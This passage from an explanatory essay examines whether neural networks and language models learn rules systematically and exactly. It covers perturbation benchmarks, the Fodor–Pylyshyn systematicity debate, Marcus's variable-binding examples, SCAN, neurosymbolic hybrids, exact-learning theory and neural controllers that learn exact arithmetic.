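Most of these tests apply each change at a single strength. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) started from the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic and applied six kinds of harmless change, each at five strengths. It tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini, all well behind the best models of 2026. The paper defined a model's collapse point as the lowest strength at which its accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems.

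None of the four models collapsed under paraphrasing or layout changes, even at the highest level. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the first level of irrelevant context, and Phi-4-mini at the second level of spelling errors and other noise. All four eventually collapsed when the text included conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore the original task. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only at the highest level, and they withstood every other harmless change.

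Golsefid also made questions unanswerable in five ways. The prompt told the models to explain the problem instead of inventing an answer.

| Why the question has no answer | How often models recognised it |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| It cites made-up evidence | 78–90% |
| Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74% |
| It involves a made-up entity | 33–67% |
| Its premise is impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for Phi-4-mini |

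When a question had an impossible premise, the models usually did the arithmetic anyway and returned a number. For example, a question might say that Oliver picked his kiwis on 30 February, which is impossible but doesn't affect the sum. A missing number is much harder to overlook because the calculation can't be done without it. Phi-4-mini was the weakest of the four models on ordinary problems but by far the best at spotting impossible premises, so a model that answers consistently under harmless changes won't necessarily notice the changes that matter.

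### Why are stronger models steadier?

Errors from harmless restatements generally shrink as models get stronger. In tests by Kirtane and colleagues, two of the smallest models lost 10 to 12 points, while GPT-5 lost 0.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2. *Magenta* (2026) reports a similar pattern on paraphrased problems from the 2026 AIME. A model with 375 billion weights fell from 90% to 86.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30, and a related model with 7 billion fell from 80% to 70%. When connected to a proof checker, both models solved every problem in both versions.

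But the errors haven't disappeared. For *MathAdv* (2026), experts restated theorem-proving problems without changing the underlying reasoning. Most models solved the original and failed the restatement more often than the reverse, although there were few such cases.

These comparisons can't identify the cause, because stronger models differ from weaker ones in several ways. One possibility is more training data, which may include restated problems or even GSM-Symbolic itself. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions with one added clause. It improved slightly on questions of that kind but got worse on questions with two added clauses. They took this as a sign that more data would not help. But all 10,000 questions came from 50 templates, and in the regression experiments on task variety, more examples of too few tasks also made models worse at new tasks. The result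 is therefore weak evidence that more varied data would not help.

Longer reasoning is another possible remedy, but the evidence for it is not encouraging. Akimitsu found that irrelevant passages reduced accuracy about as much in models that reason by default as in models with no reasoning mode. In tests by Kirtane and colleagues, the ordinary version of Phi-4 scored 48% on the original problems and about 49% on the reworded ones, while a version trained for reasoning fell from 82% to 78%, though it was still far more accurate on both. A fairer test would vary how much the same model can reason.

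Stronger models may also stay steady on school maths just because they find it easy. If so, they might be less steady on problems near the limit of their ability. The evidence on difficulty is mixed. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports that models were more robust on easier problems in one collection and less robust on them in another. Most of the reversal seems to come from one type of rewrite, which the researchers applied to 88% of the easiest problems in the second collection but only 45% of the hardest.

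Finally, stronger models may have learned more general circuits, though accuracy scores can't confirm this. Researchers could test it as in the proposed experiment on counting pencils and chickens, by disabling the components a model uses for the original question and checking whether it also does worse on the restated versions.

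## What is the case for building in symbolic structure?

Symbolic structure makes some kinds of robustness automatic. A program that adds up kiwis gives the same total for Oliver and for Maria, because the sum doesn't depend on the name. Critics of neural networks have argued since the 1980s that human thought has this kind of structure and that ordinary networks lack it. Their first argument was that people who can think certain thoughts can also think related ones.

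### Systematicity

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They used it to argue against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple connected units.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast learning a language with memorising a phrase book. You could memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows their native language this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by saying that sentences have parts. If "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases, and a sentence can be made from a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, then a grammar that produces "John loves Mary" also produces "Mary loves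 John". They conclude that thoughts must have parts too.

A network might have one unit for "John is the one who loves" and another for "John is the one who is loved". These units are no more closely related than any other two, so a network could easily have one and lack the other. Its reasoning could have similar gaps. It could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or make the inference only if it had learned the premises on a certain day of the week. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that someone could build a network without such gaps. They object that connectionism allows the gaps just as easily, so it can't explain why people don't have them.

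A connectionist could instead design a network whose internal states do have parts, with rules for combining them. But Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that this network merely implements a symbol system, much as a computer chip implements a program. *Systematicity redux* describes a dilemma in which connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, in which case it offers no alternative to one.

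Some connectionists reply that thought is less rule-like than Fodor and Pylyshyn suppose. Paul Smolensky argued that a network would represent coffee differently depending on whether it was in a can or inside a person. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that reasoning needs fixed meanings. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

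Others tried to build systematic networks. Smolensky proposed a method called the tensor product, which Marcus explains in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. Suppose the list 110 stands for John and 011 for the role of agent. Multiplying each digit of the first list by each digit of the second gives a grid with the rows 011, 011 and 000, which represents John as the agent. Adding a similar grid for Mary as the person loved completes "John loves Mary". "Mary loves John" uses the same four lists in different pairs. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models offered as replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but finds it generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

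The argument is about human minds, and it is weaker when applied to AI. A symbol system doesn't rule out gaps either, since a programmer could write a grammar in which "John" can only be a subject. An engineer doesn't need an architecture that makes gaps impossible, as long as training reliably produces networks without them. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) proposes much the same test, in which a training method that reliably produced networks that compose well would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a single such network would not.

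Another of their arguments is weaker now than when they made it. They held that a network can't have expandable memory, because adding units changes the network itself, whereas a Turing machine can be given more tape without changing the machine. That was true of the networks they discussed, but a transformer that writes out a chain of thought has something like a tape, at least until it fills its context window.

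### Variables

Marcus made the case for variables with a small example. A network with four inputs and four outputs is trained to copy binary numbers. The training examples, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, all end in 0. Given 1111, people answer 1111, but the network generally answers 1110.

The training rule explains why. For each connection,

change in weight = learning rate × error signal of the receiving unit × activation of the sending unit

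The last input is 0 in every example, so training never changes the weights on connections leaving it. The last output should also be 0 in every example, so the network learns to keep it at 0. Suppose each input connects directly to its own output with a starting weight of 0.1. Training raises the first three weights to about 1 and leaves the fourth at 0.1. For the input 1111, the outputs are then about 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, which round to 1110. What the network learned about the first three digits doesn't carry over to the fourth, because the error signal for each output depends only on that output.

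In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Marcus reports a larger version with ten digits. The network easily learned to copy when it trained on all 1,024 possible numbers. When it trained only on the even ones, it did not learn to copy odd numbers, even with more hidden units, more layers or a different learning rate. Marcus also taught a network to copy all ten digits before training it to reverse strings using only even numbers, but it still failed to reverse odd ones. People, however, who learn that W X H becomes H X W immediately see that S O C becomes C O S.

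Marcus points out that 1110 is a mathematically reasonable answer, since the last digit was never 1. He claims that people instead treat the number as a variable, x, and apply the rule "output x" to any value. Even babies seem able to do this. In one of his experiments, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to made-up sentences such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". Afterwards, they paid more attention to new sentences that broke this pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to ones that followed it, such as "wo fe wo".

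The simplest remedy is more varied data. If the training set includes odd numbers, the last weight gets a useful error signal like the others. Adding more even numbers would make no difference.

Shared weights also solve the problem. If every output is w times its input, with the same w for each digit, the network can learn w = 1 from the first three digits and copy 1111 correctly. Marcus considers a similar device, which passes the digits one at a time through a single copying unit. But he counts it as an implementation of symbol manipulation, because the unit acts as a variable and its activation as the variable's value. Calling a network that learns to manipulate symbols a "learned hybrid" follows the same reasoning.

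Another possible remedy is to represent each item by several units that it shares with other items, so that no item is entirely new. Marcus objects that such representations can become ambiguous. Suppose units 1 and 2 stand for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penny, and 2 and 4 for Mike. To answer "Arthur and Victoria", a network has to turn on all four units, which could equally mean "Penny and Mike". Large language models partly avoid this ambiguity because they write their answers one token at a time.

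Transformers share most of their weights across positions, and attention can copy an item from one place to another, as induction heads do. A transformer could therefore learn to copy every digit, including a final 1, even if it never saw one in training. But it also receives information about position, so it could equally learn that the last digit is always 0. Both rules fit the training data, as with the two rules for brackets, and the architecture doesn't determine which one the transformer learns.

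In 1998 Marcus concluded that only a system with innate machinery for manipulating symbols could extend such rules to new items. The symbol-like circuits that Llama3-70B developed during training are evidence against this, since they apply the same kind of rule as the babies did. He could reply that attention is innate machinery for handling variables, although its designers did not write in any particular rule. His argument is still correct about networks with separate weights for each position, and it explains well why a narrow training set can produce a narrow rule.

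### Composition: SCAN

The debate about systematicity long relied mostly on thought experiments. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned it into a test for modern networks. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, each paired with the actions it stands for. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times. They trained recurrent networks of 180 designs on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

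| Commands in the test | Accuracy of the best design |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

The networks were very good at recombining familiar pieces. One of the better designs, trained on only 4% of the commands, got about 93% of the others right. But the networks almost completely failed at "jump twice", even though their training included "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump".

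The difference between "turn left" and "jump" helps explain the failure. Many other commands, such as "walk left", involve a left turn, so the networks had seen that action in many contexts, but they had seen the JUMP action only as the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni also compared the internal vectors for different commands. The similarity between "run" and "look" was 0.73, while the command most similar to "jump" scored only 0.15. The network had not learned that "jump" was the same kind of word as the other verbs.

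When the training data also contained 8 combinations with "jump", the best network got 38.3% of the others right. This rose to 77.8% with 16 combinations and 88.4% with 32. Someone who had understood the rule would not improve gradually like this. Even the successes with "turn left" were odd, as one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but not the simpler "jump right and turn left".

These results favour the critics, at least for recurrent networks with ordinary training. The review *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) concluded that such networks generalise by similarity, as Fodor and Marcus had conjectured. Lake and Baroni conceded that seeing "jump" only on its own may give a network too little evidence that the word behaves like "walk". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) avoided this problem by testing new combinations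 of familiar words, and the networks still failed.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) also questioned the test itself. In *Jump to better conclusions*, they found that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalisation it was meant to measure. Models that did well on it did not necessarily do well on the reverse task, turning actions back into commands. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes an experiment in which convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their errors followed no clear pattern, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

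### The 2023 sequel

Lake and Baroni had suggested in the SCAN paper that training a network on many problems with similar rules might teach it general rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using a small standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Each training episode used a different made-up language. The network received up to 14 examples and then had to interpret new instructions in that language. The meanings of the words changed between episodes, so memorising them did not help. After training the network on 100,000 such languages, the researchers froze its weights and tested it on a new one.

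In the test language, "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Other words worked like functions:

- "x blicket y" means x, then y, then x again.
- "x kiki y" means that y comes before x.

So "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", "kiki" puts the blue circle first, which gives blue, green, red, green.

The researchers gave the same test to 25 people. On average the people were right 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, the people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The scores are close partly because the researchers deliberately included typical human mistakes in the training data, at about the rate that people made them. When the network gave its single best answer each time, the most systematic of ten training runs got everything right.

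They also returned to SCAN, this time without human mistakes in the training data. Both columns in this table are for the same transformer architecture:

| SCAN test | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with training on many episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Random commands | 100% | 99.98% |
| New combinations with "jump" | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| New combinations with "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
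| New combinations with "opposite right" | 0% | 99.94% |

So the change in training made the difference, and Lake and Baroni added no symbolic machinery to the network. But they did supply a little structural knowledge. They created the SCAN episodes by swapping the meanings of words of the same type, which requires knowing which words share a type.

The new method did not help with longer action sequences, where the network got every answer wrong. It also got every answer wrong on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a similar test that uses English sentences. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works on new questions as long as the episode resembles the training episodes, but not when the episode is of an unfamiliar kind. The network also can't output a symbol that was never in its vocabulary, which is close to Marcus's original problem.

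Lake and Baroni present their results as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* disagrees, because the network still fails on several examples that require composition. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports failures at three levels and adds that the challenge was never about imitating human behaviour. The failures matter for both AI and a theory of the mind, but the objection about imitation matters much less for AI, because users need the behaviour itself.

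The 2023 result supports the view that a standard network can learn to compose, but it also supports the critics' doubt that ordinary training is enough, since the researchers had to design a stream of tasks that rewarded composition. Large language models do not usually train on a stream like this, but *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a similar ability to combine new concepts emerges in them from ordinary text. It suggests that a model can predict some text only by combining new ideas as they come up, so training on enough text provides the same kind of practice. This is plausible, but the paper says the cause is less clear than in the designed experiments.

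### Six complaints about purely neural systems

Belle and Marcus make a more practical case. They say purely neural models are weak at structured reasoning, need large amounts of data, have difficulty using expert knowledge, are hard to explain, lack guarantees, and have trouble when conditions change.

Belle and Marcus's evidence on structured reasoning is dated. They cite the original SCAN experiments rather than the 2023 sequel, and their evidence about language models comes from studies published between 2022 and 2025. Their complaint about explainability is that networks are black boxes. This is still mostly true of large networks but a little too strong for small ones, whose circuits researchers can sometimes decode completely. Their other four complaints are stronger.

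One argument for building in symbolic structure is that it can reduce the amount of data a system needs, since many applications lack the large datasets that neural networks require. On SCAN, a person needs one example of "jump", while the best recurrent network still made mistakes after 32 combinations. The hybrid system that answers questions about objects in a scene needed only a tenth as many examples as the purely neural one. The counterargument is that a network can train on related problems in advance. After training on 100,000 made-up languages, Lake and Baroni's transformer could learn another from 14 examples. This works only where someone can find or generate enough related problems.

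**Expert knowledge.** A pharmacist who knows that patients must never take drugs A and B together can add this to a symbolic system as a single rule. A network that learns from old prescriptions would have to infer the rule, and the records may not show whether the combination is dangerous or just rare. Sutton objects that methods with hand-built knowledge eventually lose to methods that use more computation, but extra computation does not help when the data leave out the relevant fact. A language model can read the rule in its prompt, which makes the knowledge much easier to supply, but the model may not always apply it.

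A neural network gives probabilities to possible outcomes, including ones that break the rules. It might, for example, prescribe drugs A and B together once in 1,000 prescriptions, even though they shouldn't be combined. A symbolic check can reject every prescription that contains both. This guarantee is probably the best practical argument for symbolic structure, but it covers only the rule as written and the facts as recorded. If a patient's record leaves out drug A, the check will let drug B through.

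**Changed conditions.** Belle and Marcus argue that a model that learns the distribution of its training data has no inherent way to handle a different distribution, and that retraining is often expensive. The rule about the two drugs works equally well in a hospital with a different mix of patients. But rules go out of date, and a hybrid can still fail through its neural part. If the network misreads the label on a bottle, the system will apply the rule correctly, but to the wrong drug. Training on more varied data can also help, as CLIP's robustness to natural changes in photographs suggests, though it doesn't protect against every kind of change.

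### Logic in the loss function

Neurosymbolic systems differ in where they incorporate rules. One approach adds the rules to the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to lower. Breaking a rule then increases the loss, as a wrong answer does.

Suppose a network gives a separate probability to prescribing each of two drugs, and a rule forbids prescribing both. If the network gives drug A 0.8 and drug B 0.6, and we treat the two choices as independent, the chance of breaking the rule is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The chance of obeying it is 0.52, and a natural penalty is −log(0.52), or about 0.65. If the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, the chance of obeying the rule rises to 0.91 and the penalty falls to about 0.09. Computing this penalty doesn't require knowing the right prescription, so the network can also learn from patients whose records don't include one.

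Methods of this kind differ in how they interpret the network's outputs. The semantic loss treats them as probabilities, as in this example, whereas others treat them as degrees of truth. If the network's output for "needs drug A" is 0.5, the statement "the patient needs drug A or does not need drug A" still has probability 1. In a common version of fuzzy logic, however, "or" takes the larger of the two values, so the statement is only half true, and training would try to correct the output even though it doesn't violate the statement.

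A logical penalty can use expert knowledge and may reduce the data needed. Its main weakness is that it applies the rule only during training. Nothing checks the network's answers afterwards, and Belle and Marcus acknowledge that the network may not obey the rule.

### Neural predicates in logic programs

In ordinary logic programming, a predicate is a statement that is true or false of something, such as "this image shows a 3". DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply the probability that such a statement is true, and a logic program then reasons from that probability.

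Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits, and the training data give only the images and the total. The network thinks the first image is a 3 with probability 0.7 and an 8 with probability 0.3. It thinks the second is a 5 with probability 0.9 and a 6 with probability 0.1. The program combines these:

| Reading of the two images | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 0.63 |
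| 3 and 6 | 9 | 0.07 |
| 8 and 5 | 13 | 0.27 |
| 8 and 6 | 14 | 0.03 |

If the right total is 8, only the first reading fits. The program contains the rules of addition, so gradient descent can work backwards through it and raise the probabilities of 3 and 5. The network learns to read digits without labels for individual digits, and doesn't have to learn addition. Belle and Marcus note that the gradient calculation is essentially the same as for the semantic loss. Here, though, the program remains part of the system after training, so the total always follows from the digits that the network reads.

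However, the network may learn to read the digits wrongly. If the training data show only whether the total is odd or even, a network that reads every digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0, gets every answer right. Each digit switches between odd and even, and the two switches cancel out in the total. For example, the network would read 3 and 5 as 4 and 6, and both totals are even. If the system then has to give the actual total, it will output 10 instead of 8. Belle and Marcus cite research which found that hybrids can learn concepts different from the intended ones. Adding logic therefore doesn't remove the problem of shortcuts, and the data still have to distinguish the intended reading from the others.

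### Translation into a solver

The third design keeps the network and the logic almost entirely separate. In systems such as Logic-LM, a language model translates a question into formal logic and a solver works out the answer. For example, the question might say that all gronks are bleems and all bleems are blickets, and ask whether all gronks are blickets. The translation is:

1. For every x, if x is a gronk, then x is a bleem.
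2. For every x, if x is a bleem, then x is a blicket.
3. Does it follow that, for every x, if x is a gronk, then x is a blicket?

The solver returns "yes." It uses only the form of the statements, so the words in them could be anything. The same approach works for factual questions. When someone asks ChatGPT how far Chicago is from Tokyo, a plug-in can turn the question into a query to Wolfram Alpha, a system that looks up and calculates answers.

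This design needs no special training and can use existing solvers. It gives the strongest guarantee about the reasoning, but none about the translation. If the language model turns "all gronks are bleems" into "all bleems are gronks", the solver will reason correctly from the wrong premise. The program that worked out how long Mike spends on his letters had the same weakness. Belle and Marcus cite 2023 tests by Marcus and Ernest Davis in which language models with tools had mixed results on problems that combined science and mathematics. The models often lacked the common sense to turn the problem into a calculation, and did not seem to reliably understand how to use the tools. Better language models should reduce both kinds of error, so this design benefits from progress in deep learning more than it competes with it.

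### What symbols cost

Someone has to supply the symbolic knowledge. Belle and Marcus accept that a complete description is out of reach for almost every application, and that most statements are hard to call true without exception. For example, a rule against combining two drugs may have an exception in an emergency, and that exception may have its own exceptions. Probabilistic logic allows for uncertain statements, but it needs probabilities, which usually come from data. Systems can also learn some rules, which reduces the work but again raises the question of whether they have learned the right ones.

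Symbolic methods also work badly on raw sensory data. A black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has 2^256 possible forms, or about 10^77, and nobody can write rules that directly specify which of them show a cat. Belle and Marcus conclude that a purely expert-driven approach is unlikely to succeed on such data unless neural networks do this part of the work. Building in symbolic structure also takes engineering work, because the field has no standard framework and designers have to choose a type of logic and decide how much the system should learn.

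Belle and Marcus call hybrids probably necessary, partly because it is hard to imagine another approach that would deal rigorously with expert knowledge and correctness. They also concede that hybrids are not sufficient on their own, and warn that formal rules may miss harms that nobody can quantify. Their argument for necessity is reasonable where a system must provably obey a written rule, but much less convincing for composition and variables, where networks have already learned from examples some of what critics thought designers would have to build in. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus makes the more modest claim that hybrids are "a stronger starting point", with the potential to generalise better and work more efficiently. This is easier to defend because it could be true even if a purely neural system eventually learned the same skills.

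## Can a network learn a rule exactly?

Suppose a network gets each step of a long calculation right 99.9% of the time. If its errors are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, while a program that follows the rule completes them correctly every time.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Steps until the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
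| 99% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, by the same arithmetic, a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. It also found that language models' accuracy per step isn't constant and that models may correct their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) therefore treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline, not an established law. In practice, long tasks tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. *LEAD* (2026) adds that larger models make fewer errors per step, but that this alone doesn't stop errors from accumulating.

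Learning a rule exactly means getting it right on every input, not only on most inputs from the training distribution. A system that has done this makes no errors that could accumulate when it applies the rule repeatedly.

### The argument that intelligence needs exactness

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) argues that exact learning is essential for general intelligence. Deduction needs every step to be correct, but ordinary training only lowers the average error over some distribution of inputs. Developers can't know in advance what people will ask a general-purpose system, so they want it to do well on every distribution, which means being right on every input. By this standard, a network that is wrong on one input in a billion has not learned the rule.

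Their main example compares two possible rules for a pair of 50-bit numbers, "the left number is at least as large as the right" and "the left number is larger than the right". The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 10^15 random pairs. A learner trained without an equal pair can't determine which rule produced its labels.

In general, let q be the chance that a random input separates the two most similar rules under consideration. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than

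1/(2q)

examples, every learner has at least a 25% chance of failing on at least one of the rules. With that few examples, the chance of seeing no separating input is at least a half. When that happens, the data look the same under both rules, so the learner must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. For the 50-bit numbers, the bound is about 560 trillion examples. Getting the average error down to 1% takes only about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

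A learner could escape this bound on one particular rule by favouring it from the start. The second theorem rules that out for symmetric learners, whose results change in step with certain changes to the data. A transformer trained from random weights on a yes-or-no task treats the two labels alike and has no initial preference among input symbols. Swapping every 0 and 1 in the inputs reverses the order of the two numbers, and flipping every label then turns "at least as large" into "larger". The transformer must therefore be equally good at learning either rule, and it needs as many random examples as a learner that favours neither at the start. Simple feed-forward networks trained with gradient methods face the same limit.

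The theorem assumes that the training distribution has the same symmetry. It also doesn't directly cover a pretrained language model, which already treats 0 and 1 differently. Most importantly, the huge number depends on sampling pairs at random. If the two numbers were equal in 1% of the training pairs, the bound for separating these two rules would fall to 50 examples. A teacher who knows the rule can easily include such pairs, and the paper proves that a well-chosen set of at most 2d + 2 examples is enough to teach any linear rule on d bits to one standard type of classifier. For two 50-bit numbers, that is 202 examples. But the right set depends on both the rule and the learner, and gradient descent was very slow to reach the exact solution even with a good set.

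Written reasoning helps, but it didn't make learning exact in one experiment. A transformer trained on small logic problems with the steps written out solved 100% of new problems from the same generator and 99.9% of those from a different one.

### How strong are the objections?

One objection is that existing methods are working, and that developers may eventually remove every mistake that matters by adding data wherever a model fails. György and colleagues accept that this could happen. But they argue that rare mistakes become a safety problem once systems have more power to act, and that stating the real goal would speed up progress.

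Another objection is that nobody can check whether a network has learned a rule exactly. Even comparing two 50-bit numbers involves 2^100 possible inputs, too many to test. They answer that exactness can be a sensible goal for designing learning methods even where it is hard to check, and that mathematical verification might replace exhaustive testing.

A third objection is that a symbolic solver can do the reasoning. György and colleagues reply that a network still has to translate the input into symbols without error, unless the input is already symbolic, as in a board game. They cite a system that translated mathematical problems correctly 76% of the time for familiar kinds of problem and 46% of the time for unfamiliar ones.

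The paper makes a good case that average accuracy is the wrong target for long deductions. It is less convincing about general intelligence, because people also make mistakes in long sums and check their work to catch them. A system that finds and corrects its errors could be reliable without learning every rule exactly.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that for some collections of rules, even an endless supply of examples is not enough. In his setting, a learner receives the values of an unknown function one at a time and names a program after each. It succeeds "in the limit" if, from some point on, it always names the same correct program. Gold showed that no learner can do this for every computable function from inputs and outputs alone.

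For any given learner, the proof constructs a function it cannot learn. The function's values begin with a run of zeros. The learner must eventually output a program that predicts another 0, because the function that is always 0 is one it has to be able to learn. At that point, the next value is 1. Zeros then follow until the learner again predicts a 0, and the next value is again 1. This pattern repeats forever, so the learner has to change its program infinitely often. Yet a computer could generate the whole sequence by running the learner, so the function is computable.

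This has less bearing on arithmetic than it may seem to. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, prove that inputs and outputs are enough to learn a function if it belongs to a class with a known type of time limit, such as the functions computable in polynomial time. Addition and multiplication are in this class. The learner tries programs from the smallest up and picks the first that gives all the right answers within the time limit. The method is impractically slow, though, because the number of programs to try grows faster than exponentially with the size of the right one.

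They also prove that every computable function becomes learnable in the limit if the learner can watch an expert compute it. When the expert is a Turing machine, the learner sees what the machine reads and writes on its tape and where it moves next, but not its internal state. The tape holds all of the machine's unlimited memory, so the only hidden part is a controller with a finite number of states. Learning any program from such traces therefore reduces to learning a finite machine.

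### Exact addition from 40 examples

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that gradient descent can learn exact arithmetic under idealised conditions. The networks have two layers and infinitely many hidden units. This infinite width allows a formula to give the average output after training for any new input, as a weighted sum of the training answers. The weights depend on how similar the new input is to each training input.

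The training examples are local instructions rather than complete sums. For example, one instruction is that two 1s in the same column leave a 0 and produce a carry. Adding two 10-bit numbers takes 40 such instructions, while there are about a million possible pairs of numbers. A special encoding makes the instructions perpendicular to one another, so each either matches part of the current sum or doesn't. Matching instructions push an output bit up, and the others can push it down slightly. For addition, it would take four unwanted pushes to cancel a correct one, and there is never more than one unwanted push. The average output is therefore positive exactly when the bit should be 1.

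The output of a single trained network varies randomly around this average, so the method trains many networks, averages their outputs and rounds the result to 0 or 1. It then feeds the rounded result back in for the next step. With enough networks, there is a high probability that every step is correct for every pair of numbers. The number of networks required grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

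This is a proof of exact learning by gradient descent, but the researchers worked out the procedure themselves, breaking addition into instructions and encoding them. The networks learn to carry out that procedure, and a loop outside them repeats it. They also have a fixed input size, so adding longer numbers requires new training.

### A controller that learns to add on a grid

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) removes the length limit by keeping the numbers outside the network. A sum such as 101+11 is written on a grid that can grow as needed. At each step, a small neural controller reads only the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and either moves one cell or stops.

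The training data are traces of a hand-written expert program that uses the schoolbook method. The expert takes the digits of the second number one at a time, carries each across the grid and adds it to the first number. Here it adds 1 to 011:

| Symbol read | What the expert is doing (hidden) | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding a one | 0 | Left |
| 1 | Carrying | 0 | Left |
| 0 | Carrying | 1 | Down |

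The result is 100. The controller receives every column except the second. It must infer that something hidden distinguishes these steps from others, because the expert leaves a 1 unchanged and keeps moving if it is only passing over that cell on its way across the grid.

The controller's memory is a list of numbers, h, with 11 entries for binary addition. For each symbol x, it has three tables of weights, A, B and C. One step works like this:

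1. Multiply B[x] by h to get a score for each symbol it could write, and write the one with the highest score.
2. Multiply C[x] by h to get a score for each possible move, and make the highest-scoring move.
3. Multiply A[x] by h to get the new memory.

In the simplest exact solution, h has a 1 in the place for the current state and 0 everywhere else. In the first row of the table, the 1 is in the place for "adding a one". Table B for the symbol 1 gives the highest score to writing 0, table C gives the highest score to moving left, and table A moves the 1 in h to the place for "carrying". Trained controllers can store the same information in less tidy ways.

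Gradient descent adjusts the tables to predict the expert's next action. The best controllers then worked on far longer numbers:

| Task | Weights | Training traces | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 891 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 8,227 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 5,280 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
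| Decimal multiplication | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

The last column gives the longest length tested, and these controllers passed at that length. The tests included numbers made of one repeated digit, such as adding two numbers that each consist of 5,000 ones, which takes just over 50 million steps. To pass, a controller had to match the expert's action at every step. With an independent error rate of one in a million per step, its chance of passing that addition would be about 2 in 10^22. Picking the highest score helps, because a slightly wrong score still produces exactly the right symbol on the grid.

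Success depended on the training settings. Five of nine training schedules for binary addition reached the 5,000-digit limit, and two of nine for decimal multiplication reached the 1,000-digit limit. Two standard types of recurrent network also passed both binary tests, so the result doesn't depend on this controller.

The most general controller had 4,335 weights and learned to run other programs. Its grid held a Turing machine's instruction table and input. Researchers trained it on 75 traces from five machines with inputs of at most five symbols. It then ran those five machines and five new ones, including machines that reverse or copy a string, on inputs of 500 symbols.

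### From weights to a proof

Passing a test at 5,000 digits doesn't prove that a controller works at 5,001. Papazov and colleagues show that no general method can choose a length beyond which testing becomes unnecessary. Two controllers could simulate the same program for one step per input symbol and act differently only if the program stops. A method that could always find a safe test length could therefore be used to determine whether any program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program.

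They therefore turned each trained controller into a small discrete machine that they could analyse. One method runs the controller on many inputs, records its memory at every step, and treats each group of nearby memories as one state. If memories in the same group lead to different actions on the same symbol, the method halves the distance that counts as nearby and starts again. The other method uses a version of the controller whose tables contain probabilities. Extra training pushes each probability towards 0 or 1, and the most likely option becomes the rule.

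For binary addition, the two methods produced machines with 22 and 17 states, while the expert's machine has 11. To prove such a machine correct, the researchers match its states to stages of the expert's procedure, such as "carrying". Then, for every symbol that can occur at each stage, they check that both machines write the same thing, make the same move and end in matching stages. The 22-state machine requires 50 checks. If the two machines have acted identically so far, their grids are identical, so they read the same symbol next and act identically again. By induction, they agree on numbers of any length.

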